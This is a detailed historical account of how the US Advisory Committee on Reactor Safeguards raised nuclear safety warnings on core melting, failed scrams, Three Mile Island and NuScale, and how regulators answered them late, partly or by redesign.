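Okrent, by now the committee's chairman, wrote the draft with two other members, Harry Monson and Nunzio Palladino. They thought a melted core was very unlikely, but they wanted the AEC to act promptly to make emergency cooling more reliable and to find designs that could withstand a melted core if that cooling failed. They hoped both would be well developed within two years. They wrote that existing designs were good enough for remote sites but not for reactors that companies might want to build in populous areas.

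The AEC had complained that the 1965 letter came without warning, so this time the committee showed the draft to Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation. Price passed it to the commissioners, who met the committee on 8 September and asked it to withhold the letter. They worried that it "might lead to misunderstanding by the public", especially since some people were already opposing Indian Point 2. Seaborg also feared that it would harm the industry. He offered to set up a task force on core melting and emergency cooling, and asked the committee to wait for its report.

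Some members protested that they had supported the two permits on the understanding that the letter would also go out. But the committee had signed both reports more than three weeks earlier, so these members could no longer make their support conditional on the letter. Other members thought the task force was a good idea and hoped the draft had already shown the commissioners how serious the matter was. They also worried that acting hastily would help critics in the industry who called the committee capricious or hostile to reactors. The committee agreed to wait. NRC's *ACRS 1966 Letter Reports*, a dated list, has no letters between 16 August and 8 October.

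The committee did put part of its advice in writing that autumn. *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program* (1966), sent to Seaborg on 12 October, placed research on molten fuel first. The committee also urged the industry to study designs for an accident in which a pipe broke and emergency cooling then failed. It left out the two-year target, the warning about populous sites, and any mention that the containment might fail.

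The duty to publish covered the two August reports but not the draft letter, which was general advice. Even a duty to publish every letter the committee sent would not have covered it, because the commissioners stepped in before it was sent. The members could have put the warning in their report on Indian Point 2, which the AEC had to publish. Instead, as in 1965, they wrote a favourable report on the plant and addressed the general hazard in a separate letter. This made it easier for a divided committee to agree, but the law did not require the AEC to publish the most worrying part of its advice.

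Outsiders had little chance of hearing about the draft in any other way. The committee told Seaborg that it held all its discussions in private in a letter of 3 August 1966 about a new public information law, *PL-89-487, Amending Section 3 of the Administrative Procedure Act*. It later argued, in *Immunity from Subpoena for Members and Records* (1968), that its members should not have to testify about its work, although four of them had done so at the Fermi hearing. Drafting sessions are now open, so outsiders would be more likely to learn of a similar draft.

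### What the Ergen task force found

Price chose William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and a former member of the committee, to lead the task force. Of the other eleven members, six came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutes. The AEC wanted a report in about two months. In December 1966 Ergen warned the committee that, with this membership, the report might be "too optimistic". He and a minority of the task force later considered publishing a dissent because they thought many of the conclusions rested on judgement rather than fact. They dropped the idea when their colleagues agreed to revise the text.

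The report came out in October 1967, a year after the task force began work. According to Walker, it was the first time officials publicly acknowledged that the containment could fail after a loss of coolant. If the largest cooling pipe broke and emergency cooling did not work, molten fuel would probably get through the containment within a few hours to a few days. But the task force thought that existing cooling systems, if properly designed, were reliable enough to prevent this. It recommended more research on emergency cooling and higher standards for pipes, pumps and valves. It suggested only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on the committee's other question, how a plant might survive a melted core.

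The AEC did little to draw attention to the report. Its staff had drafted several press releases, including a long summary, and the Commission chose the least informative. It also withdrew the report's serial number, which made copies harder to obtain.

The staff thought the task force was too optimistic about the evidence for emergency cooling, and the committee was even more critical. On 26 February 1968 the committee thanked the task force but told Seaborg it was disappointed to find so little about new designs in the report. It asked again for a "vigorous program" of research on large-scale melting and for studies of ways to protect a plant from it. According to Nuclear News, the report and the committee's advice led to important research, including the AEC's later study of the probability of severe accidents.

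### From the failed tests to the rule of 1973

The AEC did change its main safety experiment, the Loss-of-Fluid Test, for which it was building a small reactor in Idaho. It had planned to let the core melt and study the results, but in 1967 it decided to test emergency cooling instead. Its contractor expected to begin tests with a nuclear core in 1971, but by early 1970 the AEC expected them to begin in late 1974. Poor management by the contractor, the redesign and strict quality standards caused delays. The government was also cutting budgets, and the AEC gave priority to breeder reactors. Its annual spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971.

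Meanwhile the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards kept pointing out gaps in the research. In April 1967 it told Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the AEC, that studies of emergency cooling had neglected the effects of fuel losing its original shape. The problem came up again in early 1971, when Oak Ridge researchers found that the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, might swell by more than 100 per cent in an accident, which could block the flow of water. Industry tests had suggested a maximum of 60 per cent. The researchers also found that the tubes could become brittle at lower temperatures than manufacturers had claimed, depending on how long they stayed hot.

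By then a different set of tests had gone badly. In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho heated a model core with electricity, let its cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant from reaching the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break. The model was a poor copy of a commercial plant, with a core nine inches long instead of 144 and one cooling loop instead of two to four. But nobody had predicted the result, and that failure cast doubt on the calculations engineers used for real reactors.

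The AEC tried to keep the results inside the agency, and at first did not even tell the Joint Committee. On 26 May 1971 the *Washington Post* reported them on its front page. On 19 June the AEC issued interim criteria for emergency cooling without waiting for its own task force to finish studying the problem. Cladding could not exceed 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit (1,260 Celsius) in an accident, and it had to cool before it became brittle. Manufacturers also had to assume that the first part of the emergency coolant would be lost. To comply, a few plants would have to cut their power, by an estimated 2 per cent at Indian Point 2 and 7 or 8 per cent at two reactors in Florida. The committee broadly approved the criteria, but only as an interim solution.

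The AEC had hoped to reassure the public and the boards that ruled on licences. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded to oppose the misuse of technology, replied that the temperature limit of 2,300 degrees was too high and the computer calculations inadequate. The head of nuclear safety at Oak Ridge told the AEC privately that his staff doubted whether the limit was low enough to keep cladding from becoming brittle in every case. In December 1971 the licensing board for Indian Point 2 announced that it did not have enough information about emergency cooling to grant the plant an operating licence.

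The AEC then held a national hearing on the criteria from 27 January 1972 to 25 July 1973, with about six months of sessions. In December 1973 it announced a final rule that lowered the limit on cladding temperature to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius) and also limited how much of the metal could oxidise, which depends on time as well as temperature. This partly met the Oak Ridge researchers' objection. In 1966 the committee had wanted plants to be able to withstand a melted core if emergency cooling failed, but the rule did not require this. According to Jordan's review, Okrent still thought after the Three Mile Island accident that reactors would probably need new features to withstand a melted core.

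### Whether publication would have brought the rule sooner

The best evidence that it would have done so is how quickly the AEC moved in 1971. For years the committee had asked the AEC to give this research higher priority, with little effect. Once the test results were public, the AEC issued criteria in less than a month, and Seaborg telephoned the government's budget office to ask it to restore research money "on a crash basis". The office offered $2 million. If the committee had published a blunt letter in 1966, the AEC might have felt some of this pressure before it cut the research.

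On the other hand, the Ergen report made the main fact public only about 14 months after the committee wrote its draft, but no rule followed until the tests went wrong three years later. The comparison is imperfect, because the task force surrounded the fact with reassurance and the AEC played the report down. But the AEC also lacked data on emergency cooling. It had new criteria for pressure vessels within 21 months because it could build on an existing engineering code, while emergency cooling required experiments that nobody had done in 1966. The cooling criteria it rushed out in 1971 took another two and a half years to settle.

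Publication would probably have started the public argument earlier and brought more money for experiments. The rule might then have come a year or two sooner. Publication would probably not have produced reactors that could survive a melted core. The AEC had published the committee's request for designs that could survive a burst vessel, but the staff largely ignored it.

The quieter route is defensible. The committee thought a melted core was very unlikely, and it had just told the public that both plants could run without undue risk. A public quarrel could have made manufacturers less willing to change their designs at its request. By waiting, the committee got a task force and eventually a published report, and the AEC redirected its largest safety experiment. At Okrent's suggestion, the staff also told the owners of older reactors, some with "virtually no" emergency cooling, to study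 the problem as a top priority.

But the committee had already won the improvements at Dresden and Indian Point during its reviews when the commissioners asked it to withhold the letter, so it did not have to keep quiet to get them. Secrecy also did not protect public confidence for long. Walker concludes that the AEC badly damaged its own credibility in 1971, partly by hiding the test results. The committee had also agreed to wait for a task force report without controlling who wrote it or when it would be finished. It expected a delay of a few months, but the task force took a year, and by then both plants were under construction.

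## Shutdown failure and Three Mile Island: warnings that were answered late

In 1969 the committee took up another hazard common to many reactors, the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed. This time the members put their warning into reports on individual plants, which the AEC had to publish. The regulator still took 15 years to make a rule, so secrecy cannot explain the delay. A second warning, about small leaks and a misleading gauge, circulated inside the NRC in 1977 and 1978 but had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania by the time of the accident there in March 1979.

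### One fault that disables every backup

Several times a year, a power reactor has an ordinary disturbance, such as the pumps that supply water for making steam stopping or the plant losing its connection to the grid. Engineers call this an "anticipated transient". If it is serious enough, the protection system should push the control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core within seconds and stop the chain reaction. This fast shutdown is called a scram. If the rods stay out, the reactor keeps producing heat that the plant may be unable to remove, and in some conditions the core could melt.

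Designers guard against this by duplicating equipment. Suppose that opening either of two circuit breakers releases the rods, and that each breaker sticks once in 1,000 demands. If the two failures are unrelated, both breakers will stick once in a million demands. But the breakers may be the same model, and the same technician may have used the wrong lubricant on both. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, both will stick about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. These are called common-cause failures, or common-mode failures in older documents, and adding a third identical breaker does little to prevent them.

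E. P. Epler, a consultant to the committee, warned early in 1969 that a common-cause failure could disable the protection system. (The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* dates his warning to February, Nuclear News to January.) The committee responded quickly. In its reports on the Hatch plant in Georgia and the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, it asked the applicants to study ways to keep such a failure from blocking a scram. It also asked for design features that would make the consequences tolerable if a scram failed anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* quotes a stronger statement from September 1970, in which the committee expected serious events "at an unacceptably high rate" once a large number of reactors were running.

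### Disturbances multiplied by failures

The committee's reasoning in 1970 was essentially that the expected number of scram failures each year equals the number of disturbances a year times the chance that a scram fails when needed.

Both numbers were disputed. Minogue (1983), in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)*, a paper from the NRC's research director, put the average at ten disturbances a year for each reactor. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the utilities fund, had counted only 3.52 significant ones, a figure the NRC staff rejected. The staff estimated the chance of scram failure at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per demand, based on an operating record with one potential failure.

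| Disturbances per reactor per year | Chance that a scram fails | Failures per reactor per year | Expected interval with 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 years |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 years |
| 3.52 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 2,800 | 28 years |
| 3.52 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 28,000 | 284 years |

Only some failed scrams could do serious harm, and the staff put the frequency of those at about 2 in 10,000 per reactor per year, or one every 50 years among 100 reactors. They proposed an objective of one in a million, which is 200 times lower. Even the most favourable row of the table is 35 times that objective, so besides counting fewer disturbances, EPRI had to show that scrams were more reliable than the staff thought, or that very few failures could do serious harm.

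EPRI tried to show the first. It wanted to count 100 to 200 tests a year of the electrical parts at each boiling water reactor, and 24 to 100 at each pressurised water reactor. A larger number of successful tests would support a lower estimate of the failure rate. The staff replied that testing one channel reveals little about a fault that disables all the channels together, and that full tests took place only once a month.

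*Anticipated transients without scram*, a journal article on EPRI's work, objected instead that the models of scram reliability were too pessimistic, because they predicted significantly more failures than had happened. That is a fair criticism of a particular model, but a record without failures is weak evidence about events this rare. Even the worst row of the table implies an average of only half a failure in 500 reactor-years of operation.

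The staff considered making disturbances less frequent but decided the necessary reduction was too large to be practical. The remaining options were better shutdown systems or equipment to limit the damage when shutdown failed, and both cost money at every plant.

### From the staff's position of 1973 to the rule of 1984

By September 1973 the AEC's staff largely agreed with the committee. Their report, WASH-1270, discussed how often a scram might fail, proposed a safety objective and called for measures to limit the consequences of a failure, but a rule did not follow for another eleven years.

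A timeline that General Electric showed the NRC in September 1978 helps explain the delay. It listed each of the regulator's demands beside the company's reply (GE, 1978). General Electric answered the 1969 request in March 1971, with a study of common-mode failure in electrical systems, and answered WASH-1270 in June 1975. The staff then issued status reports with a safety goal of one in ten million, and General Electric replied with two more documents in 1976. In 1978 the staff wanted companies to design plants for a failed scram as they did for a broken pipe, and would give no credit for improvements to the scram system. General Electric took its case to the committee's subcommittee that August.

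The company did answer, typically after a year or two, and each answer led to another round. NRC's *Item 9 ATWS Former USI*, the agency's short history of the issue, describes "several years of discussions with vendors" about their models. Meanwhile, the regulator kept licensing plants. It could do so because it had classed the problem as "generic" (common to many plants), and it did not have to solve generic problems before licensing individual plants.

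On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama pressed the scram buttons during a routine shutdown, and 76 of the 185 control rods failed to go all the way in. Inserting the rest took several more attempts and about a quarter of an hour. The reactor was already at reduced power and suffered no damage. In that design, water pressure drives the rods, and the water they displace needs an empty pipe to flow into, but the pipe had water in it. This common-cause failure was hydraulic, while General Electric's 1971 study had looked at electrical systems.

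On 4 September 1980 the staff asked the Commission to propose a rule. They had also finished reviewing ten years of work on the subject that year, so the timing does not prove that Browns Ferry prompted them. Joseph Hendrie, a former chairman who was still a commissioner and became chairman again in 1981, offered an alternative, and a group of utilities petitioned for a third version. In November 1981 the Commission invited comments on all three. The staff's version called for an individual evaluation of each reactor. Hendrie's relied mainly on programmes to keep shutdown systems reliable, along with some new hardware. The utilities' version listed specific changes for each type and make of reactor.

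Minogue reports that 31 of the 39 comments on the three versions came from utilities. The most common view was that the NRC needed no rule, but that if it insisted on one, it should choose the utilities' version. In July 1982 the NRC set up a task force to settle the matter.

On 25 February 1983, the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically. The protection system sent the signal, but both trip breakers stayed closed. An operator shut the reactor down by hand after about 30 seconds, and nothing was damaged. Investigators found that the breakers had also failed three days earlier, but nobody noticed because the operators had pressed the manual button at almost the same moment. In the earlier argument over test data, EPRI had told the staff that breakers were not the main source of unreliability.

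The events at Salem best explain why the regulator finally acted. Minogue wrote that they "caused a concerted effort to expedite action on the rulemaking", and the staff had a final rule ready for the commissioners by July. The staff considered withdrawing the proposals and dealing with unreliable plants one at a time, as many utilities wanted. They rejected this because shared faults had now occurred, and because one rule would take less work than arguing with each licensee.

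But the NRC already had three drafts and a task force by the time of Salem, and much of the rule came from the utilities. The staff adopted their approach of prescribing equipment by reactor type, and most of their list. The staff's main additions concerned a backup system that injects neutron-absorbing liquid into boiling water reactors, and separate breakers for some pressurised water reactors. The staff put the cost at $3.5 million to $5.5 million per plant, or about $525 million in all. They also wanted a rule because no regulation dealt with failed scrams, so opponents of new plants kept raising the issue in licensing hearings, which took up staff time.

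The Commission issued the final rule, 10 CFR 50.62, in 1984. It requires a second, different shutdown system only at pressurised water reactors made by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox. The staff had proposed a companion rule to extend that requirement to Westinghouse plants such as Salem, but the final rule instead requires those plants to have separate equipment that starts the backup water supply and stops the turbine if a scram fails.

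Part of the delay can be defended. According to Minogue's paper, the intervening years produced "a full understanding" of what each change would do, and the individual evaluations in the staff's version would have been more expensive. But reactors remained at risk in the meantime. If an average of 50 reactors operated over the 15 years, the staff's estimate implies roughly a 14 per cent chance of at least one serious event. None happened, but that was not a small risk to accept while exchanging reports with manufacturers.

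### Before Three Mile Island

Companies seeking a licence had to analyse accidents in which one component failed. Epler had worried about a disturbance combined with a failed shutdown. At Three Mile Island 2, on 28 March 1979, the shutdown worked, but other things failed together.

The accident began when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that controls the pressure in the cooling system. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water was in the whole system. But the leak at the top made water surge up into the tank, and the gauge read high while the core was running short of water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. They did not recognise for more than two hours that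 they were losing coolant, and much of the core melted.

Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and a consultant to the committee, had warned in 1977 that the pressurizer level did not reliably show how much water was in the core and could lead operators to cut off emergency cooling too early. He was studying very small leaks in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, a larger model than the company's reactors at Three Mile Island.

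TVA sent his analysis to Babcock & Wilcox in 1978, but the manufacturer had given operators no new instructions on the point by the time of the accident. Jesse Ebersole, a committee member who had also worked at TVA, passed a handwritten version to an engineer on the NRC's staff and drew on it for questions about Pebble Springs, a plant planned in Oregon. In a January 1978 memo, NRC staff told colleagues who reviewed licence applications for future plants that the pressurizer level could mislead operators, but nobody sent the memo to those running existing plants.

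The committee never put Michelson's warning in a letter before the accident. Ebersole asked his questions as an individual member, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no committee advice to publish or answer. A letter might have made little difference, because operators follow procedures and take instructions from the manufacturer and the regulator, and somebody would still have had to turn the warning into a new procedure.

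While reviewing Three Mile Island 2 in 1976, the committee made a broader written recommendation that various possible accidents, including unlikely ones, be studied further before the plant entered commercial operation. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which John Kemeny chaired and which reported in October 1979, the staff classed this as a generic issue. The plant got its operating licence two years later with the issue still open. The Kemeny commission gave failed scrams as another example of the staff classing a problem as generic and leaving it unresolved.

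The NRC had also seen the misleading gauge in a real incident. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, a relief valve stuck open and operators interrupted the emergency water supply. The NRC's published description of the incident left out the interruption and listed the event as a valve malfunction. One of its inspectors raised the operators' action in 1978 and spent about five months trying to get a response. He went to two commissioners a week before the accident at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny commission concluded that the pressurizer problem had come up at various levels of the NRC and "fell between the cracks".

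In its *Interim Report on Recent Accident at the Three Mile Island Nuclear Station* (1979), issued ten days after the accident, the ACRS formally recommended new analyses of small leaks at all pressurised water reactors, down to the smallest that could matter. It also asked the NRC to quickly consider an instrument that would show the water level in the reactor vessel itself. Both recommendations were close to Michelson's concerns of two years earlier.

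### What the inquiries made of the committee

The Kemeny commission valued the committee as the only body independent of the NRC's staff that regularly reviewed safety questions, but found it poorly equipped for the work. Its members were part-timers who generally met once a month for a limited time, and they had no firm guidelines. They tended to concentrate on their own specialities, which fragmented the review. With so few staff of their own, they "must rely heavily on the NRC staff for follow-up of their concerns", often the same people the committee had criticised.

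*ACRS Role in the Regulatory Process* (Fraley, 1980), a memo from the committee's executive director, reproduces the Kemeny commission's proposed remedies. The commission recommended that members stay part-time, since full-time federal employment might compromise their independence and quality. It said the committee should have more staff and should no longer be legally required to review every application. When the committee did review one, it should be able to join the licensing hearing as a party and require a formal response to anything it submitted. It should have similar rights in NRC rulemaking, including the power to start a rulemaking on any generic safety issue it identified.

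A second inquiry, which the NRC commissioned from the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, took a different view of part-time work. It suggested that committee members also sit on a new, full-time Nuclear Safety Board. In minutes from February 1980, ACRS (1980) records that the committee's procedures subcommittee opposed a joint body. (Fraley's memo calls the Kemeny commission's report the "Rogovin Report", so it is easy to credit Rogovin with recommendations that were not his.)

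The committee agreed that it needed more help and asked for ten more senior staff. It did not want to be a party in hearings. Members could already attach dissenting comments to a letter, and the committee thought that sending them to argue individually would damage its habit of reaching conclusions together. It preferred a change in the law that would make every recommendation it made on a licence application a substantive issue at the hearing, without making its members answer subpoenas.

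The committee's chairman, Max Carbon, told the NRC in December 1979 that there had been "significant problems with the nature and timeliness" of the staff's responses to the committee. He accepted some of the blame, because the committee had not always made clear which concerns were urgent or why it held them. In 1976 it had agreed to a procedure by which the staff could ask for clarification, but the staff seldom used it. Carbon also complained that the commissioners often passed the committee's letters straight to the staff. This was usually sensible, but some recommendations needed a decision on policy or money that only the commissioners could make.

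### How a power to start rules became a right to a reply

The duty to respond in 10 CFR 2.809 came from the Kemeny commission's recommendations. The documents show that it was narrowed along the way, in large part by the committee itself.

In January 1980 the committee told the NRC that it agreed with "the thrust" of the proposal that it should be able to start a rulemaking, but believed the NRC would start one "as a matter of course" when the committee recommended it. The following month, the procedures subcommittee wrote a draft based on this position, under which the committee would recommend a rule and the NRC would respond on the public record within a reasonable period, such as 30 days. The drafters thought this would also meet the Kemeny commission's demand for a formal response, at least for rules.

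The drafters wrote more about when the committee should comment on rules the staff were already writing. If it waited until after public comments and hearings, it would see a finished product, but by then the staff's positions would have hardened and any big change could mean starting again. If it commented before the public did, the staff would be most receptive, but the committee might never comment on the text that became law. The drafters wanted to avoid commenting at the very late stage and to choose among the other stages case by case.

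The NRC's general counsel, Leonard Bickwit, sent the commissioners a first set of procedures in March 1980 (Bickwit 1980, *ACRS Participation in Rulemaking*). The chairman, John Ahearne, commented that they needed more development. A year later Bickwit submitted the text of 2.809 and described its handling of the committee's recommendations as consistent with what the President's Commission had recommended. The reply period was now 90 days.

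The record of the decision, NRC's *Affirmation Session 81-15* (1981), covers a two-minute meeting on 9 April 1981. The commissioners had approved the regulation by three to one. Victor Gilinsky opposed paragraph (a), which contains the duty to respond, but supported paragraph (b), on the committee's role in rules under development. The record does not include his reasons. All the commissioners agreed to a separate memorandum of understanding between the committee and the staff's most senior manager.

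The committee gained the right to recommend a rule and receive a response. That right would not have covered its 1976 request, which concerned a single plant, Three Mile Island 2.

Section 2.809 would also have done little about failed scrams if it had existed in 1969, because it sets a deadline for the Commission's reply but not for its decision. The Commission could have replied that it was studying the matter, which was true in one form or another for most of the 15 years.

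There is no good evidence that written answers became faster or fuller after 1981. A few surviving replies allow only a limited comparison. In a reply from about 1978, the staff told the committee they had not finished reviewing a programme to monitor vibrating water pipes at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania. The programme had ended in August 1977, and the company had sent its last additional information in March 1978. After the accident, the staff answered the committee's comments on the NRC's plan of reforms one by one. The committee had wanted a coordinated study of how plants remove heat after shutdown, and the staff agreed and rewrote the relevant task.

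That second answer is fuller, but it came before 2.809, when the whole agency was under pressure to show that it had learned from the accident. Determining whether the regulation or the memorandum improved matters would require comparing the dates of the committee's letters and the staff's replies over several years on either side of 1981. Neither the agency nor the committee seems to have published such a comparison. The committee did keep a public list of the generic issues it had raised, which it started before the accident, when no regulation required the NRC to answer. The list sorted the issues into resolved and pending, and the 1977 edition briefly noted what had settled each resolved issue.

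## Containment pressure and NuScale: one recommendation rejected, one met by redesign

The regulator took 15 years to act on the committee's warning about failed scrams, but it never rejected the warning outright. In 2011, in a later dispute over the pumps that cool a reactor after an accident, the Commission voted four to one against the committee's advice. In 2020 the committee and the staff disagreed about a small reactor from the Oregon company NuScale Power. This time the committee put the question off to a later review rather than press for a vote, and NuScale dealt with most of it in its next design.

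### Pumps that need an intact containment

When a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the lost coolant collects at the bottom of the containment and pumps send it back to the core. This water is hot, and its pressure drops as it enters a pump. If the pressure drops too far, the water starts to boil, and bubbles form and collapse. Engineers call this cavitation, and it may damage the pump or cause it to deliver too little water.

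A pump's protection against cavitation is its net positive suction head, the amount by which the pressure at the inlet exceeds the pressure at which the water would boil. Engineers express it as a height of water:

Available head = (containment pressure − boiling pressure) ÷ (water density × gravity) + height of water above the pump − friction losses

Suppose the water is at 100 degrees Celsius, where its boiling pressure is one atmosphere. If the containment is also at one atmosphere, the first term is zero and only the height of the water contributes. But an accident fills the containment with steam and heats the air. If the pressure rises to one and a half atmospheres, the pump gains the equivalent of more than five metres of water. A company that includes this gain in its safety analysis is taking "credit" for containment accident pressure.

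The committee had objected to the practice long before. *Use of Containment Accident Pressure in Analyzing Emergency Core Cooling System* (Borchardt, 2011), a paper to the commissioners from the staff's most senior manager, traces the dispute to 1970. That year the regulator accepted a committee recommendation and issued guidance that designers should count only the pressure present before the accident. It did not apply the guidance to plants that already had licences, and over the years the staff allowed many exceptions. By 2011, 60 of the 69 operating pressurised water reactors and 19 of the 35 operating boiling water reactors did not meet the guidance.

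The question became urgent because owners wanted to run existing reactors at higher power. More power means more decay heat, hotter water and less margin at the pumps.

The committee's objection resembled Epler's point about common-cause failures. If the pumps depend on pressure in the containment, a leak could stop them from cooling the fuel, which could then melt and release radioactive material through the same leak.

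The members wanted to restrict the credit rather than ban it. Each owner would first have to show that it could not practicably remove the need for the credit by changing equipment or requalifying it for the conditions. The owner would then have to show, with a risk study of that particular plant, that the added risk was small. The study would have to cover fires, earthquakes and operators' mistakes.

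Borchardt conceded for the staff that the credit could make core cooling more dependent on the containment, which would be "a reduction in defense-in-depth", the NRC's term for using several layers of protection. But many reactors already depended on the containment to some degree, because they drew their emergency water from it. The staff added that no regulation required the layers to be independent, that owners regularly tested containments for leaks, and that pumps could tolerate some cavitation.

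The staff had also studied the risk at one kind of boiling water reactor and found the credit added very little to it. The committee pointed out that the study omitted earthquakes, fires and operator actions. That was a serious gap, because an earthquake could break a pipe and open a leak at the same time.

The staff's answer was mostly legal. They could demand a risk study for an ordinary licence amendment only if special circumstances cast doubt on whether the regulations gave adequate protection, and they had found no such circumstances. They also declined to judge whether an owner could have avoided the credit by changing its plant, because they saw their job as evaluating the proposal the owner had submitted.

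### How the dispute reached the Commission

The Commission can settle a disagreement between the committee and the staff only if someone raises it. In this case the committee did so at its regular public meetings with the commissioners.

After two such meetings in 2008, the commissioners told the staff to keep working on the differences. The committee set out its position in a letter to the staff's most senior manager on 18 March 2009, and reminded the commissioners of it that December, according to the NRC's transcript. NRC's *Meeting with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2010) shows that the dispute was one of four main subjects at the next meeting, in June 2010. The commissioners then ordered the staff to write down where they agreed and disagreed with the committee. Borchardt did so in a paper of 31 January 2011 and asked for a decision.

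By then the staff had two applications for higher power on hold because of the dispute. The committee's non-binding advice was costing two owners time. (Applications for Nine Mile Point and Point Beach did not need the credit, and the committee planned to review them as usual.)

The paper offered two options. Under the first, the staff would resume the two reviews and use new guidance on pump margins, but would not consider the committee's remaining concerns. They would also delete the old guidance that discouraged the credit. Under the second, they would resume the reviews while studying whether any plants should have to give up the credit. The staff recommended the first.

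The committee wrote to the Commission on 17 February that the credit was "a serious compromise of the independence of the prevention and mitigation functions". The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted for the committee's position the next day. The other four commissioners voted for the staff's position. NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2011) contains all five commissioners' reasons.

George Apostolakis, a former chairman of the committee, wrote the argument that the rest of the majority adopted. He noted that the agency defined defence in depth as a series of protective measures but did not say that they had to be independent. Against this, the committee could cite a 1998 guide that listed "independence of barriers is not degraded" among the signs of defence in depth. Apostolakis thought another item on the list was closer to the essence of the concept, a reasonable balance between preventing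 core damage, preventing containment failure and limiting the consequences. He wanted the staff to rewrite the guide in more precise language. He also accepted that "reasonable people may disagree" about whether the credit upset the balance.

William Magwood was confident that the public was adequately protected, but he thought the committee had found real gaps. The NRC had never comprehensively assessed how the containments of older boiling water reactors might leak in earthquakes or fires, or after operator errors. He recommended that the agency do so and formally consult the committee on the scope. He was also "quite frustrated" that the decision had taken so long.

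The decision is dated 15 March 2011, four days after the earthquake that led to the Fukushima accident. All five commissioners had voted by 4 March, so the accident did not affect the result.

### What the committee lost and kept

The committee lost its argument about two applications, and the option the Commission chose also removed guidance the committee had won in 1970. The NRC's staff drew a blunter conclusion than Magwood's, writing in slides for a meeting with owners of pressurised water reactors that the vote "confirmed that reliance on CAP [containment accident pressure] is not a safety issue".

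In February 2014 the staff cited the 2011 decision as a reason to reject other advice from the committee, according to a committee letter on the NRC's website. While reviewing the US-APWR, a new pressurised water reactor design, the committee had asked for more realistic calculations of pump margins that explicitly included uncertainty. But Borchardt had written the two options for reactors already in operation, and the committee referred pointedly to the staff's "interpretation" of Commission policy. NRC's *Credit for Containment Accident Pressure* (2014), the agency's tracking record for the letter, shows that the staff had until 22 May to prepare a reply for their most senior manager to sign, with copies to the commissioners.

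The committee did change how companies calculate the margin. Its March 2009 letter recommended that owners who relied heavily on the pressure account explicitly for uncertainty. The staff consulted two pump experts and wrote guidance on how to do this. In May 2010 the committee welcomed the guidance as "an improved framework". The Commission kept it, and the industry added it to a revised technical report on pump margins. William Ostendorff, who voted with the majority, said the committee's criticism had improved the agency's knowledge of how the pumps behave.

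The committee therefore got better calculations but not the two requirements it most wanted, a search for alternatives and a risk study at each plant. To impose either one, the staff would have had to ask owners for something no regulation required.

### How diluted water could restart NuScale's reactor

NuScale's reactor is much smaller than the plants in the pressure dispute. In the first version, each module produced 160 megawatts of heat and about 50 of electricity, and up to 12 modules sat in a shared pool. Water circulates through the core without pumps. The core heats the water, which rises through a central chimney called the riser, then cools and sinks through the space around it, called the downcomer. In an accident, five valves open to let steam out of the reactor vessel and water back in.

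The committee examined this version closely. ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020) lists 40 meetings between March 2016 and July 2020, and 27 earlier reports. (The titles of two of the 27 suggest that they are the staff's replies.)

The hardest problem was boron, which is dissolved in the cooling water to absorb neutrons and restrain the chain reaction. When the water boils, nearly all the boron stays behind, so the steam condenses into almost pure water. During prolonged emergency cooling, boron builds up around the core while the downcomer fills with this purer water. The core stays shut down as long as the purer water remains in the downcomer. If something pushes it into the core quickly, the chain reaction can restart and release enough energy to damage the fuel.

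Once the emergency valves have opened, the operators will eventually want to refill the vessel and return it to a normal shutdown condition. The water they inject can push the diluted water into the core, and they would have no way to measure how the boron was distributed.

NuScale had not properly analysed the boron dilution. An NRC staff document states that the company wrote an internal report on its error on 27 February 2020, after the committee had pointed out the dilution in its meetings. The NRC's staff was also asking about it. Shanlai Lu, an engineer on that staff, writes in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* (2020) that NuScale first evaluated the problem while it was answering a request from the staff and working on design changes.

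By June, NuScale had added holes to the riser so that borated water could mix with the water in the downcomer, and had changed the conditions that open the emergency valves. These changes solved the problem until the valves opened. The water level then fell below the holes, and within a few hours the downcomer could contain too little boron to prevent a restart.

On 1 June the committee wrote that it could not "reach a final conclusion on the safety of the NuScale design" until the issue was resolved to its satisfaction. The staff's reply a month later, NRC's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020), answers the letter point by point and promises further evaluation on several matters. Its entire response to the statement quoted above is "The staff acknowledges the ACRS's viewpoint," which shows that an agency can reply to every recommendation without giving each a substantive answer.

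Lu had meanwhile taken up questions that members asked on 3 June about what operators would do after the valves opened. He estimated that spraying cold water into the top of the vessel could replace all the water in the core with diluted water in less than a minute, and that flooding the containment could do the same in about 15 minutes. Either might restart the reactor even with every control rod inserted.

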